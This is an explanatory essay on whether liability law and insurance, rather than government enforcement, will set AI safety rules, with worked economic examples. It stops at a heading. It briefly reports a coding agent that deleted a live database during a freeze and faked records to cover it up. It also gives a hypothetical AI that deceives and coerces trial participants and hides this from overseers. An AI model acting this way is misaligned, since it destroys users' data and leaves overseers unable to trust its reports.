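# Will AI safety rules come from liability and insurance rather than from government enforcement?

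## What the forecast says and how liability and insurance work

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. With liability insurance, an insurer agrees to pay on a firm's behalf, up to a stated sum, in exchange for a regular fee called the premium. Both exist mainly to compensate people and spread losses, but they can also change how a firm behaves. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Insurers have a reason to turn careless customers away or charge them more, since they would have to cover the accidents, and in some industries they have written their own safety rules.

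Some researchers, policy analysts and insurers now expect AI safety rules to come from liability and insurance. The alternative is direct government enforcement, in which a legislature or agency sets rules and backs them with inspections, fines, orders or bans. Either route could bind both developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which build AI models, and deployers, which use those models in a product or business.

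### The forecast and its three versions

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, sells insurance for AI agents, so it profits if the forecast comes true. These agents are systems that take actions such as moving money or editing files with little human supervision. AIUC's July 2025 essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* presents standards, audits and insurance as reinforcing one another. A standard lists safeguards, an audit tests whether a firm has them, and the insurer sets its price based on the result. When the company launched that month, Fortune (2025) described the audits as attempts to make agents fail, leak data or act dangerously.

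In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Gregory C. Allen writes that insurance "has quietly become the most important de facto regulator of U.S ...". Allen says many businesses treat activities they cannot insure as forbidden. The report's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, promotes state-licensed private bodies to check AI systems, and Allen recommends licensing such bodies. Allen also concedes that insurers currently regulate "by withdrawal", mostly by seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies. This is evidence that insurers have power over whether firms use AI, but weaker evidence that they make AI safer, since a firm that loses its cover does not learn which safeguards would win it back.

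Private rules may come before government ones because AI moves so fast that it "will undermine state capacity" to deal with it, according to Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive. He was speaking in *What Will You Build For*, an interview series from the Cosmos Institute, whose venture arm backs AIUC. Kvist thought it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act would take effect before superhuman AI arrived. Parts of the Act have applied since 2025, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives his worry some support.

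People who share the general expectation disagree about how large a role government would keep. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, comes closest to the strong version, in which private rules replace statute. Two of the three co-founded AIUC, and the other was then a consultant to it. Their model is Benjamin Franklin, who founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 and, they write, solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". For AI, they describe how a small vendor needs insurance to win contracts from large companies, and needs the safeguards that insurers require to get that insurance. Even they want policymakers to assign liability more clearly.

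The weak version of the forecast is that private rules add to public ones. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects that losing cover will push companies towards clearer safety standards, just as nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication normal. Riedenstein, a policy researcher outside the insurance industry, also writes that insurers "couldn't entirely replace regulators". The weak version is hard to refute, because one useful condition in one policy would confirm it, so it is more interesting to ask how much insurers add.

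In the conditional version of the forecast, private rules work only if the state requires firms to buy insurance or defines who is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance "likely will not work without liability", since a firm that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls for mandatory liability insurance, so that whoever judges a developer's risk has money at stake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance could do the most good if one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, covered the few major developers. Trout thinks this is unlikely unless lawmakers design a mandate for it.

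Trout is also the lead author of the opinion piece about Franklin and now works at AIUC, though the company did not fund the 2025 research. The strong and conditional versions are evidently closer than their slogans suggest. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees with Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two prominent sceptics, that insurance will govern AI badly without help from public policy. If they are right, insurance and government are not entirely alternatives, because a legislature that orders developers to buy cover is governing them, even if it leaves the technical details to insurers.

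### Three questions to ask of any safety requirement

Real arrangements mix liability and insurance with government enforcement, so it helps to ask, for each safety requirement, who wrote it, who checks it, and what happens to a firm that ignores it.

American fire codes show why one question is not enough, because private bodies write them and governments give them legal force. The chief drafter is the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896. State and local governments almost always adopt the drafts as law. Public inspectors then check buildings, while insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code. An owner who ignores the code may face a public penalty and may also fail to get fire insurance. Allen gives insurance most of the credit for compliance, but the codes still depend on governments for their legal force, so the case fits the weak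 version better than the strong one.

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, is purely private. The company wrote it, outside evaluators test against it every quarter, and a firm that ignores it cannot buy AIUC's cover but breaks no law. The EU's AI Act is a public rule, written by legislators and supervised by public authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An exclusion, the policy clause that removes a named risk from cover, hardly counts as a safety requirement. It may discourage a firm from using AI, but it contains no safeguard for anyone to check.

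The answer to the third question also depends on the firm. A small supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance has to accept the insurer's terms or lose those customers. A very large company can pay losses itself or set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already use captives, according to Trout, so a condition that binds the small supplier may be optional for them.

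### How a claim runs

Suppose a software firm sells stock-control services to wholesalers and adds an AI agent built on another company's model. The agent deletes a wholesaler's records after being told to leave them alone, and the wholesaler loses $3 million in orders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an AIUC-led report with co-authors from insurers, brokers and AI companies, describes a similar real case. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up.

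The wholesaler can sue the software firm (the deployer), the model's developer, or both. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with the law professor Gabriel Weil, lists negligence, product liability and the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities as the main grounds for a suit outside contract.

Under negligence law, a party is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. American courts often judge reasonable care with the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a human approval step before any deletion costs the software firm $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $3 million loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The step saves an average of 0.015 × $3 million, or $45,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out looks negligent. The wholesaler must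 also show that the step would have prevented this loss. Weil argued in the magazine Noema that under current law developers are liable only for skipping well-established precautions that plaintiffs can prove would have worked. Model training is a young field with few such precautions. Backups and approval steps are long-standing practice in software, so the deployer is easier to hold liable.

Under strict liability, the wholesaler would not have to prove that anyone failed to take reasonable care. But American courts mostly reserve it for dangerous activities such as blasting, and stock control will not qualify. Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, but the wholesaler would first have to persuade a court that the AI agent is a product rather than a service. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses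 unless the claim is based on a contract.

That leaves the contract, which often decides disputes between businesses. It sets out what the software firm promised and may cap what the firm owes. If the firm pays, it will want to recover the money from the developer, whose liability is also capped. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that had spent $40,000 on the model in that period could recover at most $40,000 of its $3 million.

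The software firm also reports the claim to its insurer. The firm's policies for professional errors and cyber incidents may not mention AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI losses into those that policies expressly insure (affirmative cover), those that older policies might cover without naming AI (silent cover), those that insurers exclude, and those that private insurance can't cover. Trout and colleagues put more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC clearly has an interest in the matter.

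The duty to defend is one of two duties an insurer usually has when a policy applies. It requires the insurer to pay for lawyers when the allegations, if true, could fall within the cover, even if they later prove groundless. Whether the insurer must do so therefore depends largely on how the plaintiff words the complaint. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its negligent design had made users addicted to social media.

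The insurer has to pay once there is a settlement or judgment. If the policy has a $100,000 deductible, which the software firm pays itself, and a $5 million limit, the insurer would pay $2.9 million of the wholesaler's $3 million loss. Had the loss been $8 million, the software firm would have had to pay about $3 million. If the policy excluded AI, the firm might have had to pay for the whole loss and its lawyers. An insurer that has paid can generally seek to recover the money from the developer in its customer's place, but the $40,000 cap still applies.

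An insurer can introduce a private safety rule when a policy comes up for renewal. It may raise the premium, or refuse to renew until the firm has a human approve every deletion. The insurer has good reason to ask for this because a firm has less reason to be careful when someone else pays for its losses, a problem known as moral hazard.

### Pooling and correlated loss

An insurer can promise to pay millions for a premium of thousands because most customers have no claim in a given year. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million, the insurer should expect ten claims a year, or $10 million, which comes to $10,000 a firm. If the risks are also independent, so that one firm's accident doesn't change the chance of another's, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about three claims. A year with more than 19 claims should then happen less than once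 in 200 years.

If all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the 1 per cent is the chance of a fault that hits all of them at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Pooling does not spread a correlated loss like this one. Signing up another 1,000 users of the model would double the bill.

Insurance costs more for firms that share a model than for independent firms. Regulators typically expect an insurer to withstand a once-in-200-years loss, which is about $19 million for the independent firms and the full $1 billion for the firms that share a model. Premiums supply $10 million in each case, and investors supply the rest. If investors want 8 per cent a year on that capital, each firm pays an extra charge on top of its $10,000 premium, about $700 for an independent firm and about $79,000 for a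 firm that shares a model.

Real portfolios lie somewhere between these two cases, but even a small correlation makes the number of claims much harder to predict. For N firms with loss probability p and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of claims is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With ρ at just 0.01, the standard deviation for the 1,000 firms rises from about three claims to about ten. Adding more firms then barely helps, because the standard deviation stays about as large as the expected number of claims.

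Insurers normally pass part of their largest risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan because the two are unrelated, but a faulty AI model used in both places can cause losses in both at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80 per cent of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents run on. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

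How close AI comes to the bad case is uncertain. A single decision can reach a great many users at once, as when OpenAI made one of its models more flattering in 2025 and reversed the change a week later. But Trout and colleagues point out that providers run several families of models and that most application developers keep a backup with a rival. Attacks that could disrupt nearly all agents at once have so far only been demonstrated, and none has caused a major loss. A shared fault would also do less harm to a firm that uses the model to summarise documents than to one that lets it move money.

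For now, insurers protect themselves with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars and with exclusions for failures of the underlying model. These exclusions can be hard to apply because, without good technical logs, it may be impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in how the deployer set it up. Policies also contain aggregation clauses, which define when many losses count as one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Insurers have not yet settled whether a thousand similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

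These defences limit how much a deployer's insurer can improve safety. The insurer can require backups and approval steps, but it has no contract with the developer that would let it ask for changes to the model. Those demands would have to come from the developer's own insurer, but Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer only limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones.

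## Economic theory of liability compared with regulation

If private insurers will cover only a small part of the losses from an AI catastrophe, much of the developer's incentive to prevent one has to come from the threat of a lawsuit. Economists have a standard way to assess how strong that threat is and when regulation would work better. The results differ between a chatbot's everyday mistakes and a disaster that costs billions.

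### How much care a firm takes

Suppose a firm spends x dollars a year on care, such as testing a model before release. Spending more lowers p(x), the yearly probability of an accident, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm H. The yearly cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

This sum is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm that always pays for the whole harm bears the same sum, so it chooses the x that is best for society without being told which precautions to take. Under negligence, a court has to work out the right x. A firm that spends that much owes nothing for accidents. Spending less and paying for them would cost it more, so it again takes the right amount of care. But because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen,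 it may sell too much of a risky product.

Real firms do not always pay. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, allowed for this in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). If victims sue with probability q and the firm has assets A, the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A firm that might escape a lawsuit, or could not pay in full, therefore spends too little on care. A regulator can demand care whatever the firm's assets. In Shavell's model, though, officials cannot see how much harm each firm could do, so they set one standard to suit the average firm. It is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

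Liability can work better than a uniform rule even when some firms can't pay for all the harm they cause and some victims don't sue. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best uniform rule makes each of them spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that rule even when firms have only $70,000 in assets and victims sue 65 per cent of the time, but it does worse when firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time.

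### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares the two systems on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has the advantage where firms know more than officials. This is often true of small AI harms. For example, a company that lets an agent edit its customers' records knows better than any regulator which edits are dangerous. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil similarly argues that most of the expertise on the most advanced models is in the AI companies and that government will struggle to match it. Rules can also fall behind the technology. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many rules with thresholds based on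 a model's characteristics would have missed the first "reasoning" models, though these were plainly at the frontier. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private checking.

Firms have less of a knowledge advantage over regulators when the potential harm is catastrophic. Weil says that even the leading labs do not know how to build safe systems. Shavell also extended his model to cases where officials know something about the size of the harm that firms do not, and found that regulation does better than liability if firms underestimate the danger badly enough. A government might know more than firms if it has secret intelligence about terrorists' attempts to make biological weapons. Overconfident firms would also underestimate the danger, and Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups.

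The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends more on how easily victims can trace the harm and whether a claim is worth bringing than on the size of the harm. A customer who loses $50 to a chatbot's bad advice will not hire a lawyer, but a wholesaler that loses $3 million probably will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals to address this by presuming that an AI system was defective unless the developer or deployer shows otherwise.

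In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil is more optimistic about tracing. He expects AI harms to be easier to trace to a responsible party than damage from climate change, though he accepts that the law offers no remedy for some of them, such as political disinformation. He also points out that in most American states a victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the responsible parties, which can then recover a share from the others. This helps victims, but it may not lead the right party to take care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, holding liable the one that could do so at lower cost is not always the best way to get it to take precautions. Developers and deployers are often in this situation. A developer may not know whether its customer has a human approve each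 deletion, and the customer may not know what the developer has tested.

The cost of running a liability or regulatory system matters most when harms are small. Liability costs nothing to run until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect firms that would never have had an accident. But lawyers and courts can easily cost more than a small claim is worth. Inspecting every business that uses AI would also be expensive, though the few companies that build frontier models are easier to watch, as Ball acknowledges. For a catastrophe, either approach would cost a trivial amount compared with the harm.

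These tests favour liability for moderate business losses, where the victim knows whom to sue and the firm can pay. The case for liability is weaker for harms too small to bring to court. For catastrophes, the most important test is whether the firm can pay.

### When a firm cannot pay

Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets and a model with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that cuts that chance to 0.5 per cent would save society an average of 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million a year. But the firm cannot lose more than its $20 billion, so under strict liability the precaution would save it only 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year. If the precaution costs $300 million a year, the firm will skip it, even though taking it would leave society $200 million a year better off.

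A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) found in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that negligence gives such firms a somewhat stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The firm then avoids the entire 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion, so the precaution is worth $200 million a year to it, rather than $100 million under strict liability. That is still less than the $300 million the precaution costs, so the firm would not take it.

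The same firm may run a model that it ought to shut down. Without the precaution, the model causes an average of $1 billion of harm a year but costs the firm only $200 million in expected liability. If the model is worth $600 million a year to the firm and nothing to anyone else, the firm gains $400 million by running it and society loses $400 million. The firm also will not want full insurance, because a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion a year, and $800 million of that would pay for losses the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. One remedy is compulsory insurance.

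Whether an AI company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many of the start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. Those finances are out of date. Anthropic has since raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

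Anthropic should be able to pay a $20 billion claim, but it might not be able to pay $100 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $11.5 billion in a single quarter, but *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) puts its losses this year at over $80 billion. Cash raised to build data centres may be spent before a court rules. A high valuation doesn't ensure that a company can pay, because it reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster would lower it just as victims made their claims.

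Trout doubts that this is the industry's main problem. The model assumes that a firm cares only about the assets it holds today, but a firm may also fear losing decades of future profits. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share matters more to them. If that guess is right, larger damages would change behaviour less than the arithmetic implies.

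Shavell considers several remedies besides insurance, and each has a drawback:

- A minimum level of assets would keep out some firms that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might cause an average of $100,000 of harm but several million in a bad accident. Requiring its owner to hold $2 million could exclude someone willing to pay the full $100,000.
- Courts could make a parent company or another related party pay, but this improves safety only if that party can control what the firm does.
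- Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but they are costly to impose.
- Direct regulation can require the $300 million precaution before anyone is hurt. It does not charge the firm for the risk that remains, so the firm may still run too many risky models.

### Why theorists often want both

*In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a law review reply, finds no consensus among scholars that rules applied after harm are generally more efficient than rules set in advance. Shavell recommends using both in most cases. The regulator sets a minimum standard, which constrains firms that have little to lose in court. Liability then gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower. In his numerical example, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70 when firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 per cent of the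 time. But when firms have $60,000 and victims sue 50 per cent of the time, the standard stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing. An AI catastrophe far larger than any developer's assets looks more like the second case.

Another argument for using both liability and regulation applies even to firms that can pay in full. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) starts from the fact that a firm has to choose its precautions before it knows what a court will count as reasonable care. Spending more on precautions lowers both the expected harm and the chance that a court will find the firm negligent. Firms spend too much when courts are predictable, because a little extra spending greatly reduces that chance, and too little when courts are very unpredictable, because extra spending hardly changes it.

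In the table's invented example, the best level of spending is $6 million a year. The firm's cost is its spending plus the expected harm multiplied by the chance that a court finds it negligent. As spending rises from $4 million to $8 million, that chance falls only from 55 to 45 per cent if courts are unpredictable, but from 95 to 5 per cent if they are predictable.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost, unpredictable courts | Firm's cost, predictable courts | Firm's cost, unpredictable courts and a $5m legal minimum |
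|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $10.0m | $14.0m | **$9.5m** | $13.5m | not allowed |
| $5m | $8.7m | $13.7m | $9.6m | $12.0m | $13.7m |
| $6m | $7.5m | **$13.5m** | $9.8m | $9.8m | **$13.1m** |
| $8m | $6.5m | $14.5m | $10.9m | **$8.3m** | $13.6m |

The firm picks the spending level with the lowest cost in its column, which is $4 million when courts are unpredictable and $8 million when they are predictable. A legal minimum of only $5 million moves the firm facing unpredictable courts to $6 million, the right amount. That firm now knows that no court will accept less than $5 million, which makes a negligence finding much more likely at every remaining level of spending. A minimum can only worsen the result for the firm facing predictable courts, because it already spends too much.

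AI is probably one of the unpredictable cases, since courts have few precedents for what a careful developer does. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's 1987 draft used genetic engineering as its example of a technology too new for anyone to predict the legal standard. The result depends on an assumption about how a legal minimum changes what firms expect from courts, and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the proof also needs a further, mild condition.

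Courts and regulators can correct some of each other's errors. A regulator can give firms a clear minimum before the first cases reach court, and a court can penalise a danger that officials did not foresee. Courts can do this only if a firm that follows the rules can still be sued, and theorists disagree about whether it should be. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation benefits society more than its inventor, fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. They would let compliance with safety standards block a lawsuit entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. Ball, by similar logic, would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if the developers opt in to private certification. Weil, by contrast, would have any new safety law state expressly that it leaves the right to sue intact.

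The disagreement affects the forecast because, if compliance with public rules blocks lawsuits, each new rule replaces some liability. If it doesn't, regulation and liability can grow together.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants liability to remain the main tool even for catastrophes, though he accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm that nobody could pay for. An AI disaster might leave no one alive to sue, stop the courts from working, or cost more than any firm and its insurers have. Weil puts the largest current insurance policies at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

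In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging for AI catastrophes in advance through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the actual loss. Courts would award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a much greater one.

In his example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

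A $2 billion award matches a $2 billion risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach court. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer expects to pay only $200 million for creating the risk. A court could multiply the award by ten, but $20 billion could exceed what the firm can pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses of this kind are unlikely.

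It would also be hard to prove that the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 per cent rather than 0.02 or 2 per cent, and the total award would be $200 million at the lowest figure and $20 billion at the highest. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate earlier, before they can learn from the system's failure. That is fair, although a regulator can require a sensible precaution without estimating the risk exactly. Weil also argues that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not consistently err too high or too low, but this holds only for firms that can pay. If a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $40 billion, the average award is $20 billion, but a firm with $20 billion of assets will pay only $10 billion on average.

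Causation is another obstacle, because a plaintiff must first show that the developer's system caused the smaller harm. Some routes to catastrophe would never produce a valid claim. Weil imagines Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese labs catch up, which leads OpenAI to hurry and release something dangerous. No court would hold Meta responsible for the result, so Weil suggests that open models may need some direct regulation.

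Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger. In the discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this could happen. He would make the award depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. This would give developers a better incentive, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity.

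Even a jury that accepted all these points could not make such an award under current American law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. Courts also resist punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. State courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness. But Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose criticisms Weil answers, worry that liability law develops too slowly to keep up with AI.

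Weil proposes that legislatures write strict liability and punitive damages into law before cases arise, because developers will respond only to damages they expect to pay. By February 2026, when he spoke at Harvard Law School, his proposal also included compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers would have to act first, and lawmakers willing to do that could pass safety rules directly. For catastrophes, then, even the most developed case for liability gives little support to the version of the forecast in which private rules replace statute.

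## Economic theory of insurers as safety regulators

Compulsory insurance would make a judgment-proof firm, which lacks the assets to cover the damages it might owe, pay in advance for harm that its victims might otherwise bear. But insured firms have less reason to take care, so an insurer that ignores this moral hazard will probably make accidents more common. An insurer that monitors its customers closely may make them safer than they would be without insurance.

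### When insurance raises or lowers care

Suppose an AI developer has a $2 billion liability policy and a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole amount. The fair premium, which covers the insurer's expected payments but not its expenses or profit, is 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million. A precaution, such as a team that tests every model for dangerous behaviour before release, would cost $15 million a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent. The fair premium would then fall to $20 million.

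If the insurer can see that the firm has taken the precaution, the firm spends $15 million to save $20 million in premiums. Otherwise, the premium stays at $40 million whether or not the firm takes the precaution, so the firm has no financial reason to take it.

Whether insurance has improved safety also depends on what the firm would have done without it. The table shows how much the precaution saves the firm each year, before subtracting its $15 million cost.

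| Firm's assets | No insurance | Insurer can see the precaution | Insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20m, so it takes the precaution | $20m, so it takes the precaution | Nothing, so it skips it |
| $1 billion | $10m, so it skips it | $20m, so it takes the precaution | Nothing, so it skips it |

Insurance makes the poorer firm safer if the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution. Trout calls this kind of improvement a net regulatory effect, meaning that the insurer's safety efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. But the poorer firm is judgment-proof, so it would not buy this policy unless it had to. Insurance never makes the richer firm safer, and it makes that firm more dangerous if the insurer can't see whether it takes the precaution.

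The insurer doesn't have to measure the benefit exactly, because the firm will take the precaution if its premium falls by more than $15 million, or three-quarters of the true saving. Even a discount of that size may be hard to get for a new risk. The $40 million premium is 2 per cent of the policy limit. According to Trout, cover for technology firms' professional errors usually costs 0.3 to 3 per cent. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6 to 10 per cent, and only on policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. If much of that price is a charge for uncertainty, one firm's testing team may not lower it by much.

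An insurer that can't judge how careful a firm is can still base the premium on easily checked facts, such as the firm's size and how widely it deploys its models. The firm then pays more as it expands, so it may expand less. Trout thinks this could help if competition is pushing developers to release models too fast and too widely. But such a premium would not reward a firm for testing its models properly.

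### The insurer's tools

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, lists the main ways in which insurers can influence their customers. The simplest is a deductible, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself. With a $200 million deductible, the precaution in the example would save the firm 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million a year, even if the insurer never observed it. For the saving to match the precaution's $15 million cost, the deductible would have to be $1.5 billion, which would remove three-quarters of the firm's cover. Deductibles therefore encourage cheap precautions more than expensive ones.

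Risk-based premiums charge safer firms less. Unlike a uniform rule, they let each firm choose how much to reduce its risk. A firm will do so when it costs less than the premium it saves, so one that can halve its risk for $15 million might go ahead, while one that would have to spend $30 million might pay the higher premium instead. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests tying AI developers' premiums to safety standards and certification. Some of the co-authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, which could gain from selling such cover, or for its research arm.

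Insurers need to inspect what they insure to set these premiums. In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers that send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how it disposes of waste. An AI insurer could hire people to attack a model and see what goes wrong, which Trout points out is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Inspectors can also give advice, since an insurer with claims from hundreds of firms may know better than the firm itself which precautions work.

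Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover, which is useful when they are confident that it helps but can't say how much it is worth. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, and Trout imagines AI insurers requiring defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads.

An insurer can refuse to cover a firm. Refusal puts the most pressure on the firm when its customers, its lenders or the law require insurance.

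After a loss, the insurer investigates the claim and may refuse to pay if the firm broke the policy's terms or lied in its application. Checking every application thoroughly would be expensive, so insurers often accept a firm's answers until it makes a claim. A software company that falsely said a human approves every deletion could therefore lose its cover after an accident. This threat gives firms a reason to be honest, but if the insurer refuses to pay and the firm can't afford to, the victim bears the loss.

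Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. American home insurers have funded a laboratory that simulates hurricanes to test how different buildings withstand them. Insurers also lobby for stricter laws, as car insurers did for compulsory airbags. Such laws can reach firms that no insurer covers, but the government enforces them directly.

### The dispute over how much insurers achieve

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can often regulate better than governments. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, whereas an official who makes the same mistake does not pay for the accident. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also offer lower premiums and so compete better. Insurers can also turn a vague legal duty into specific instructions. Negligence law requires a software firm to take reasonable care, for example, and its insurer can specify that the firm must keep backups.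 Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that this always works, and write that "the profit motive is not a panacea".

In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz took a much narrower view, arguing that most of these tools only limit a problem that insurance itself creates. In the table, once the insurer can observe the richer firm's precaution, it gets the firm to take it again, but the firm would have taken it without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz regard deductibles as simply a lack of insurance, since they leave part of the loss with the firm. Trout accepts that they have a point but argues that even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests.

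The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Ben-Shahar and Logue mainly compare insurers with regulators and courts, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare insured firms with the same firms uninsured. An insurer could write better rules than an agency and still only offset the moral hazard that its coverage creates.

In the Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue say that product liability insurers examine a manufacturer's designs, quality controls and sales, while health insurers rarely know which products their customers use. This is a good reason to think liability insurers are better placed than health insurers to make products safer, but it doesn't show that insured manufacturers make safer products than uninsured ones.

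Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat are more pessimistic still, arguing in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that each insurer gains in the short term from reducing its customers' risks, but insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. If the insurer in the example earned 10 per cent of its premium as profit, the precaution would cut that profit from $4 million to $2 million. The insurer might still welcome the precaution if it could keep the savings until the policy came up for renewal, or if cheaper cover attracted more customers. A legal requirement to insure would also weaken the conflict between profit and safety, because firms could not drop their cover once they became safer.

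### Trout's two-step model

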